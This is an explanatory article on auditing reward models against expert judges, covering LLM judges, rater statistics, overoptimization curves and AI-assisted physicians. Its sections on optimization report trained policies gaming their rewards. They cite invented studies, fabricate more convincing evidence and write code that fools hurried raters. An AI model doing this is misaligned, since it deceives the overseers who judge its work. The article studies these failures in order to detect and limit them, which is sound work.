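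*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that tracking raters' behavior across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. On one dataset and metric, the optimal number of raters rose from 40 to 100. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters also increased the variance. An expert audit is unlikely to have 100 raters, but the auditor can assign experts to pairs at random within their field so that, for example, no one doctor judges all the questions about one drug.

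The reported margin of error should account for judgments being grouped by lawyer and by task. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. They resampled lawyers first and then each lawyer's tasks, keeping the three judgments on a task together. Resampling the judgments individually would have treated them as independent and made the margin too narrow.

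### Using an LLM judge to stretch the labels

An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs for less than experts would charge for a few hundred. *LexRubric* describes such a judge as a cost-effective proxy for experts, because it ranked models similarly to them. But an audit that replaced the experts with the judge would inherit the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of expert labels to correct for those errors.

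In an invented audit, an LLM judge compares the answers in 10,200 pairs, and experts also judge a random 200 of these. The auditor records whether each of them sides with the reward model:

| | LLM judge agrees with reward model | LLM judge disagrees with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agrees with reward model | 137 | 13 | 150 |
| Expert disagrees with it | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

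The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Calculate how often the LLM judge agrees with the reward model on the other 10,000 pairs. Here it is 78%.
2. Measure the LLM judge's bias on the shared sample. It agrees with the reward model on 80% of pairs and the experts on 75%, so it is 5 points too favorable.
3. Subtract the bias, which gives 73%.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the LLM judge is, if the 200 pairs are a random sample. But its margin of error is 5.9 points, hardly better than the 6 points from the experts' labels alone, because the estimate of the judge's bias is uncertain.

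A better version relies on the LLM judge only as far as its verdicts track the experts':

estimate = expert rate + λ × (LLM judge's rate on the other pairs − LLM judge's rate on the sample)

The difference in parentheses is −2 points, a sign that the sample happened to contain slightly too many pairs on which the reward model does well. Setting λ to 1 corrects for the whole difference and gives 73% again, while setting it to 0 ignores the LLM judge. The best λ depends on ρ, the correlation between the expert's and the LLM judge's verdicts on the reward model. In this example both are about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 74% with a margin of about 5.2 points.

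When there are plenty of unlabelled pairs, the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls to 75% of the original, so 200 expert labels give the same precision as about 267 would without the LLM verdicts. More LLM verdicts can't lower the variance further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample.

### Why the LLM judge can't replace most of the experts

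Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on this saving in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). If the LLM judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model under evaluation, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. LLM verdicts can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the auditor collects. In an audit of pairwise choices, the limit applies when the LLM judge matches the experts no more often than the reward model does.

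Suppose a reward model chooses wrongly on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the LLM judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 100 of the reward model's errors and wrongly rejects 100 correct choices. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. At worst, the judge approves every choice the reward model makes. It still agrees with the experts on 90% of pairs, but it doesn't help the auditor because its verdict never changes.

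High agreement with experts is therefore a poor predictor of how many labels an LLM judge will save. In the invented audit, the LLM judge agreed with the experts on 82% of pairs and the reward model agreed with them on 75%, so the limit of two didn't apply. The auditor still saved only about a quarter of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured possible savings in labels on existing benchmarks. When GPT-4 stood in for the experts who compared chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the value of a label nearly doubled for some models but didn't fully double for any. On MMLU, it more than doubled only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Using the LLM judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer judges don't remove the limit if the models they judge have improved too, because it depends on how the judge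 compares with the model it is judging.

The limit has exceptions. An LLM judge that makes half as many mistakes as the reward model could make each expert label worth up to four. This may happen when the reward model was trained on non-expert labels, since it could get facts wrong that a strong LLM judge gets right. The limit also assumes that the auditor samples pairs uniformly and uses an unbiased estimate.

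Skipping the correction is risky even with an accurate LLM judge. If a developer fixes reward model errors that the judge also makes, each fix creates a new disagreement with the judge, so the improved model scores lower than the old one. Dorner and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, an uncorrected judge ranks models in reverse order of accuracy if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some it gets wrong.

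Their results cover crowdworkers as well as LLM judges. If the reward model agrees with its original non-expert labels on nearly every pair, using those labels as the cheap verdicts will reveal little about where the model is wrong.

The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a little bias to reduce variance. It jointly estimates three numbers: the failure rate of the model under evaluation, the share of failures that the LLM judge catches, and the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags. The expert sample sets a plausible range for the judge's two rates. In the invented audit, the judge caught 27 of 50 failures, so the method would restrict its estimate of the catch rate to between about 46% and 62%.

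This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A second version made separate estimates for pairs where the LLM judge was more confident and pairs where it was less confident. It lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels, but ranges set by so few labels can miss the true values and bias the result.

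### Choosing which pairs the experts judge

The auditor can also use the LLM judge to decide which pairs to send to the experts. In the invented audit, it disagrees with the reward model on 2,200 of the 10,000 pairs. Instead of sampling at random, the auditor could have experts judge 100 of these and 100 of the other 7,800:

| | All pairs | Labelled pairs | Reward model matches expert | Weight of each label |
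|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge agrees with reward model | 7,800 | 100 | 86 | 78 |
| LLM judge disagrees with it | 2,200 | 100 | 33 | 22 |

The reward model matches the experts on 119 of the 200 labelled pairs, or about 60%, but this underestimates overall agreement because difficult pairs are overrepresented. Weighting each label by the number of pairs it represents gives (86 × 78 + 33 × 22) / 10,000, or 74%.

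This sample contains 81 of the reward model's errors, while a random sample of 200 would contain about 51. That gives the developer more mistakes to learn from, but it only reduces the margin of error from 6.1 to 5.7 points. To estimate average agreement most precisely, the auditor should label about 145 pairs where the two agree and 55 where they disagree, which gives a margin of 5.2 points. The larger group needs more labels because it counts for more in the average.

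The auditor shouldn't skip the pairs on which the LLM judge and the reward model agree, since the two may share mistakes. By these figures, the reward model is wrong on about 1,090 of those pairs, which account for more than 40% of its errors.

Active sampling extends this idea by giving each pair its own chance of selection and updating the chances as labels arrive. For example, a pair can get a higher chance when the LLM judge's confidence is low. Each label's weight is 1 divided by its pair's chance of selection when it was selected. A pair with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, so one unusual judgment can distort the result. Setting a minimum chance for every pair prevents extreme weights and keeps the auditor from ignoring pairs that look easy.

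#### Rare but severe errors

Average agreement can be high even if the reward model sometimes gives a dangerous answer the higher score. If it does so on 50 of 10,000 pairs, a random sample of 200 would contain one such pair on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

The auditor can find many more by having an LLM judge flag every pair in which an answer might contain unsafe drug advice. If the judge flags 500 pairs, including 40 of the dangerous ones, experts who check 200 of those 500 at random will find about 16.

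The search can't show that the remaining pairs are safe. If experts also check 200 of the 9,500 unflagged pairs and find no dangerous preferences, the true rate there could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 140 pairs. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, experts would have to check about 3,000 pairs and find no dangerous preferences. The auditor should therefore report the dangerous cases separately, along with how many pairs the experts checked and how the auditor chose them.

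### Adding more LLM judges

Instead of relying on one unreliable LLM judge, an auditor could take the majority vote of several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this works better, using nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

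The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula used for pairs that share a prompt, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel got 72.0% of items right, and the best single model got 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

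These tasks probably exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided the annotators. If 55 annotators chose one label and 45 another, nine models that chose the second label all count as wrong, even though their answer may be defensible. But the result was similar on RewardBench, where the panel was worth 2.0 votes when judging pairs of answers.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by the same measure. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker ones that made different errors raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. An auditor should therefore not treat a unanimous panel of LLM judges as a substitute for an expert, especially where the models may all lack the same fact.

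Weak LLM judges can still help estimate how certain a verdict is. Even a judge that is usually wrong is useful if the auditor knows to reverse its votes, as with misinformed human raters. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used pairs with known answers to learn how much to trust each judge, then combined all the judges' votes into a probability that each answer was better. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 reward models as judges gave a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. Log loss penalizes assigning low probability to the correct answer, so lower is better.

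Both values correspond to typical probabilities of about 99% for the correct answer, so the practical gain is small. Such near-certainty also seems unlikely on pairs where doctors often disagree. The method also needs labelled pairs for fitting, and Li used half of each benchmark for this. In an expert audit, those labels would use up part of the small labelling budget. The fitted probability could serve as the LLM verdict in prediction-powered inference, but the auditor should use one set of expert labels to fit it and another to correct its bias.

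### Experts who can only rule an answer out

When no available expert can answer a question, an expert may still be able to rule out a wrong answer. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart without knowing what causes them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes how to measure accuracy from such judgments, which it calls complementary labels.

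For each question, the auditor picks one of the five specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to that specialist's field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. If the model's answer is right, no competent specialist will rule it out. If it is wrong, a complementary label will rule it out one time in four, since there are four wrong answers and the label is equally likely to name any of them. The share of the model's answers that specialists rule out is therefore a quarter of its error rate. For K possible answers,

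accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share ruled out

If complementary labels rule out 8% of the model's answers, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.08, or 68%. Multiplying by 4 magnifies random error, so an auditor would need about 1,080 complementary labels to match the precision of 200 ordinary ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* also gives ways to combine a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones.

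The calculation fails if the specialists aren't chosen at random. If the auditor always asks the specialist in the field the model named, that specialist will rule out every wrong answer instead of one in four, and the formula will greatly overstate the error rate.

When a reward model compares two answers, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, so complementary labels offer no advantage. They are more useful when the model picks the best of several drafts that each propose a different diagnosis. However, exactly one draft must be correct, which is often not true of free-form answers. Two drafts may name the right disease, or every draft may contain a mistake. A cardiologist's objection would still identify a real error in one of them, but the auditor couldn't use the formula to calculate accuracy from such objections.

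## Whether agreement with experts survives optimization

An expert audit measures agreement only on answers like those the experts judged. Once a developer uses the reward model to select answers or to train the model that writes them, users see the answers that the reward model scores highest. These can share a fault that was too rare among the audited answers to affect the measured agreement.

Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's drafts about drug interactions cites an invented study saying the combination is safe. The non-experts who labelled the training data found such citations convincing, so the reward model scores these drafts above all others, while doctors rank them last. When neither draft in a pair cites an invented study, the reward model agrees with the doctors. If the auditor draws pairs at random, only about 2% include one of these drafts, so the reward model agrees with the doctors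 on 98% of pairs. But if the developer has the chatbot write 64 drafts for each question and shows users the one with the highest score, 47% of users will see an answer that cites an invented study.

### Best-of-n selection

Researchers call this procedure best-of-n selection, and a larger n means stronger optimization. To compare strengths, they usually estimate how far the selected answers have moved from the starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

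KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. Let u be the share of all possible drafts that score lower than a given one. An ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of n drafts is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to fall near u. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected drafts, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

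| Drafts per question (n) | Distance from the starting policy, nats | Selected answers citing an invented study, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92 |

The formula assumes that no two drafts get the same score. If a policy always wrote the same answer, choosing the best of 256 would change nothing, and the true distance would be 0 instead of 4.55.

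### Good average scores and poor choices

Even a choice among four drafts can go badly if the audit has measured the wrong kind of agreement. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public arena for comparing chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But it picked the best of the four answers only 31.6% of the time, where guessing would give about 25%. Its choices captured 21% of the possible gain:

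share captured = (quality of chosen answers − quality of random answers) / (quality of best answers − quality of random answers)

Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. If all four answers to a hard question are poor, giving them all low marks raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time.

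On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly, which raised the share captured from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 easy pairs. Direct comparison didn't always help when there were four answers to choose from. The reference scores came with the dataset, not from experts.

An expert audit that compares two answers to the same question avoids the first problem. An audit that grades single answers, as HealthBench does, should calculate agreement within each question. Ties matter less for a reward model because its scores are rarely identical. But neither kind of audit would reveal the invented study, which rarely appears in a random pair of answers.

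### The curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of increasingly strong optimization against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized answers against a small model's score and checked the results with the large model.

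The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the large model's score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly overoptimization erodes it. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts per question. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline or made it smaller. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

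Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. Gao and colleagues also tested a common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In their setup, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not measurably improve quality at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

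They distinguish between two kinds of error in the score. The first is random noise that is independent of quality. If the score is the sum of quality and this noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. The developer gains less than the score suggests, but quality doesn't fall. The second kind occurs on answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the researchers mainly blame it when quality does fall. For instance, a model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

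These curves leave out the errors that an expert audit is meant to find. The large model was right by definition, so the experiment tests only what happens when a reward model copies its labels imperfectly, not what happens when the labels are wrong. A reward model that copied non-experts perfectly would still favor the invented study. Gao and colleagues call the omission of such errors their main limitation and give the example of labellers choosing options that only appear to match what they want.

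Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. They trained the smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each extra comparison added less. According to their theory, the number of drafts worth choosing among grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

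The pattern roughly held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. But more comparisons wouldn't correct an error that all the labellers share, such as trusting the invented study. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. A developer also can't use curves from another setting to choose a safe n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an overview of the field, warns against fitting one universal law to experiments with different tasks and measures.

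### People judging before and after training

Wen and colleagues used human raters and tasks with known answers. In two of their three settings, a policy answered two-choice questions about the long stories in QuALITY and argued for its choice. The reward model in one setting was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the one in the other on people's judgments of arguments like these. In the third setting, the policy wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for the problem, with no learned reward model. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

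Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per reading question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to rate each program and could run the code. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined the reference answer to each reading question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

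| Setting | Change in approval, points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after, % | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Training barely improved correctness in any of the settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-choice questions, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

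The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The reading questions have two choices, so the policy must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and raters were responding to a different argument for it. After training, the policy fabricated more convincing evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

Incorrect programs also became harder to catch. Before training, they typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all of a rater's three to five tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original policy's passed 58.3%, but the rater caught only the original's error. The trained policy's code was harder to read, which made raters depend more on their own tests.

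The raters didn't know which version of the policy had written an answer, and none of them judged the same question twice. They spent about as much time on the trained policy's answers as on the original's. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors when judging the trained policy, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and false approval rose much less, so the flawed rewards are the likely cause of the additional errors.

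Checking the programming reward against the same raters would have given little warning. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the raters correlated with each other (0.63). An auditor who used hurried raters as the reference standard would have approved the reward and then reported that training had improved the policy.

The experiment compares the policy only before and after training, so it can't show when approval and correctness began to diverge. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the raters' skill, and an expert with plenty of time might have rejected many of the wrong answers. The models they used had 7 billion parameters and were much weaker than current ones.

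### Refreshing the reward model during training

One remedy is to stop training when quality starts to fall, collect new expert feedback on the policy's current answers, and update the reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. The study used stronger AI models in place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

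They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, and treated these increases as the achievable gain. They then trained with scores from a copy of the weaker model instead, stopping when the expert's scores began to fall. This raised the expert's scores by about 3 points for stories (8% of the achievable gain) and about 7 points for plans (39%). The results could have been worse without expert checks, since the expert's scores helped determine when to stop.

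| How the weaker model learned to score | Stories, % of achievable gain | Plans, % of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as the expert, never updated | 8 | 39 |
| Rubrics rewritten from fresh expert feedback | up to 35 | about 35 |
| Fine-tuning on fresh expert feedback, smallest version | about 80 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on fresh expert feedback, largest version | 100 | 100 |

Fresh feedback clearly helped with stories, but for plans, rewriting the rubrics did no better than leaving the scorer unchanged. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks but needed far more feedback. Even the smallest version used 3,000 expert reviews at the start and 1,500 at each update. A language model can easily supply that many reviews, but at five minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a doctor 250 hours.

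The expert's written reasons also mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a story reward model on only the expert's numerical scores, overoptimization began within 200 training steps after every update. This suggests that developers using an audit to repair a reward model should collect explanations along with choices.

Agreement with the expert only roughly predicted the results of training. Reward models that agreed more with the expert at the start usually led to better results, but agreement fell during training. After some updates, the expert's scores dropped even though the reward model still agreed with the expert more than chance. Quality began to fall at very different points in different runs, so a developer can't safely reuse a stopping point from an earlier run.

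These results come from only one or two runs per method. The AI expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points. But human experts also disagree about principles, and their feedback might train a reward model toward conflicting standards.

### What researchers have tested in medicine, law and code

A brief search found no study in medicine, law or code in which human experts judged answers at several levels of optimization. The search covered preprints but not medical or legal journals, so such a study may exist.

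In the closest case in law, *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a hand-made reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, while the reward rose steadily. The policy had mostly stopped answering in the required form, with the share of questions answered that way falling from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the answers in that form, 55.6% were right before training and 65.7% of the roughly 35 that remained were right afterwards.

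A 256-token limit on responses probably explains much of this collapse. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until the final line, where the answer belonged, was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the policy also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The questions had known answers and no lawyers took part, so the study shows how badly a crude reward can fail, but not how a reward model trained on people's choices would behave.

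*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) used two LLM judges to grade answers to medical multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the two judges' accuracy scores fell from 0.62 for the base model to 0.31 after the researchers added their reward model to the training. LLM judges may therefore become less dependable for auditing as optimization changes the answers.

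For code, Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether agreement with experts survives optimization, with a full set of tests in place of an expert panel. Research on preventing overoptimization can also be done without new human judgments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more pessimistic way of choosing among drafts, used only public benchmark datasets.

### An audit at several strengths

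An auditor could begin with 300 medical questions held out from training. For each question, the policy generates 256 drafts plus one spare. The reward model scores the 256, and the auditor keeps the highest-scoring draft among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. Doctors compare each of these with the spare, which represents the policy before optimization. The spare is separate because a comparison draft taken from the first 4 would itself be the highest-scoring of the 4 a quarter of the time.

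Scoring 76,800 drafts takes only computing time, and the doctors see very few of them. The same draft often scores highest at two neighboring strengths, so one comparison covers both, and the audit needs about 975 comparisons on average instead of 1,200. For reinforcement learning, the auditor saves copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training and draws one answer to each question from each copy.

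Doctors should also mark any answer that contains a dangerous error, because a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are useless, as many of Sahoo and Shenk's were.

#### Blinding the doctors

Besides the usual blinding, the auditor should hide from the doctors the strength of optimization and which answer is the spare. Each comparison for a given question should go to a different doctor, because a doctor who has just read a warning about lithium will look for it in the next answer. Each batch should mix all the optimization strengths, so that if the doctors become stricter or more tired over several weeks, the change affects every strength equally.

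During reinforcement learning, the auditor sends early batches to the experts before later checkpoints exist, so each new batch should include some answers from the starting policy and earlier checkpoints. The auditor can't hide the length of the answers, and should report the average length at each optimization strength.

The doctors need enough time to look up citations, and the time limit needs to be the same at every optimization strength. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a limit long enough for ordinary answers may be too short for optimized ones.

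The auditor can also measure how often the reward model and the doctors agree on pairs of high-scoring drafts. This rate will usually be lower than on random pairs even if nothing has gone wrong, because good drafts are harder to tell apart. A low rate is a reason to read those drafts closely, but it doesn't by itself establish overoptimization, which means that the selected answers have become worse.

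#### Deciding when to stop

Suppose the audit gives these results:

| Drafts per question | Reward model's average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary draft | Doctors prefer the selected answer to the spare, % | Answers with a dangerous error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare draft | 0 | – | 4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 60 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 66 | 3 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 64 | 6 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 55 | 11 |

The reward model's score rises throughout, so it does not reveal the decline in expert preference. With 300 questions, each preference rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the difference between 66% and 64% could easily be chance, but the fall from 66% to 55% is convincing. Auditing only at 256 drafts would have shown that the answers were about as good as the policy's ordinary ones or slightly better, but not that choosing among 16 was better. The developer should stop at 16, since going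 to 64 shows no benefit and may have doubled the rate of dangerous errors.

With reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide during training whether to update the reward model. When Ye and Benton updated their rubrics, they collected 100 new expert reviews every 50 steps and updated the reward model if the expert's scores had dropped by at least one standard deviation since the last checkpoint. Checking quality directly in this way took far fewer reviews than measuring agreement precisely, which took about 1,000.

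Their rule could miss a slow decline, because each checkpoint may be only slightly worse than the one before. Comparing each checkpoint with the best so far would avoid this. Frequent checks produce false alarms. If quality never changes and each check has a 5% chance of suggesting a fall, 20 independent checks will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. After an apparent fall, the developer can pause training and have doctors judge a second sample before deciding whether to continue. If dangerous errors rise, the developer should stop training until someone has found the cause. Ye and Benton found overoptimization difficult to reverse, so the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint instead of trying to fix the fault with more training.

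Luck probably explains part of the best checkpoint's result, since the developer picked it from several uncertain results. The doctors' feedback may also have gone into the reward model, as the expert's did in Ye and Benton's experiments. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs one last audit, with new questions and doctors who haven't seen its earlier answers.

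## Whether AI assistance biases the expert reference

Doctors who audit a policy's answers may want an AI assistant to look up citations and point out errors. The assistant can make the doctors more accurate but the audit less reliable. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the reward model, doctors who trust it will approve those mistakes, and each approval will count as agreement between the doctors and the reward model.

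Suppose a reward model chooses between two answers in each of 100 pairs, and 20 of its choices are wrong. An AI assistant flags 10 of those errors and agrees with the reward model on the other 10. Experts working alone misjudge a random 10% of the choices. With the assistant, they make almost no mistakes where it is right, but they approve 7 of the 10 wrong choices it agrees with.

| Reward model's pick | Assistant | Answers | Experts alone approve | Experts with assistant approve |
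|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 86 |

The reward model is right on 80 of 100 items. Without the AI assistant, the experts are 90% accurate and catch 18 of the model's 20 errors. With it, they are 92% accurate but catch only 13. The unaided audit puts the reward model's accuracy at 74%, which is too low because of the experts' random mistakes. The assisted audit puts it at 86%, which is too high because the experts miss more of the model's errors.

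The assistant and the reward model probably share some errors, since even LLM judges from different families tend to make the same mistakes. The harm depends on how often experts accept the assistant's errors. They may do so because of automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and neglect contrary evidence. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whichever opinion comes first, can favor either the assistant's answer or the expert's own first impression.

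### Trials with physicians

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to 70 physicians, along with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Some physicians consulted it from the start and others only after writing down their own answers.

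In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the choice made by CORA, an assistant built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the textbook or guideline passages it cited. They could then change their answer.

| Trial | Physicians alone, % | Physicians with AI, % | AI alone, % |
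|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 85 | 87 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |

The first two trials graded reasoning as well as diagnosis, while the third counted correct answers. (Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but their results give 87%.)

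In the first trial, physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, although it far outscored them when used alone. They may have received worse advice because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone. They may also have dismissed good advice that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

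#### What happened when the AI was wrong

The counts that Chanda and colleagues report can show whether physicians adopted the AI's errors, which average scores can't. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, and the physicians' accuracy on those rose from 73% to 90% after they saw its answer. On the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, their accuracy fell from 52% to 34%.

Overall, the physicians' wrong answers fell from 215 to 128. But the number of questions that both they and CORA got wrong rose from 44 to 61, or from 20% to 48% of the physicians' errors. This would be a good trade for treating patients, but it is much less clearly good for an audit, because the experts' remaining errors overlap far more with the AI's.

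The physicians also rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. The passage may have persuaded some physicians, while others may have accepted the answer first and then been more inclined to rate the passage as supportive.

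*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which some physicians received AI recommendations containing deliberate errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who received the original recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it scored about 62% on the three with errors.

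Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the trial measured. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent AI assistance from biasing experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes very experienced radiologists whose accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

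#### Whether explanations protect experts

When an assistant explains its reasoning, experts can check that reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists were randomly assigned to work on 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, while a diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear gain.

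When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw its ranked list of possible diagnoses gave the wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-4 was wrong on 4 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 7 when it ranked diagnoses. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4.

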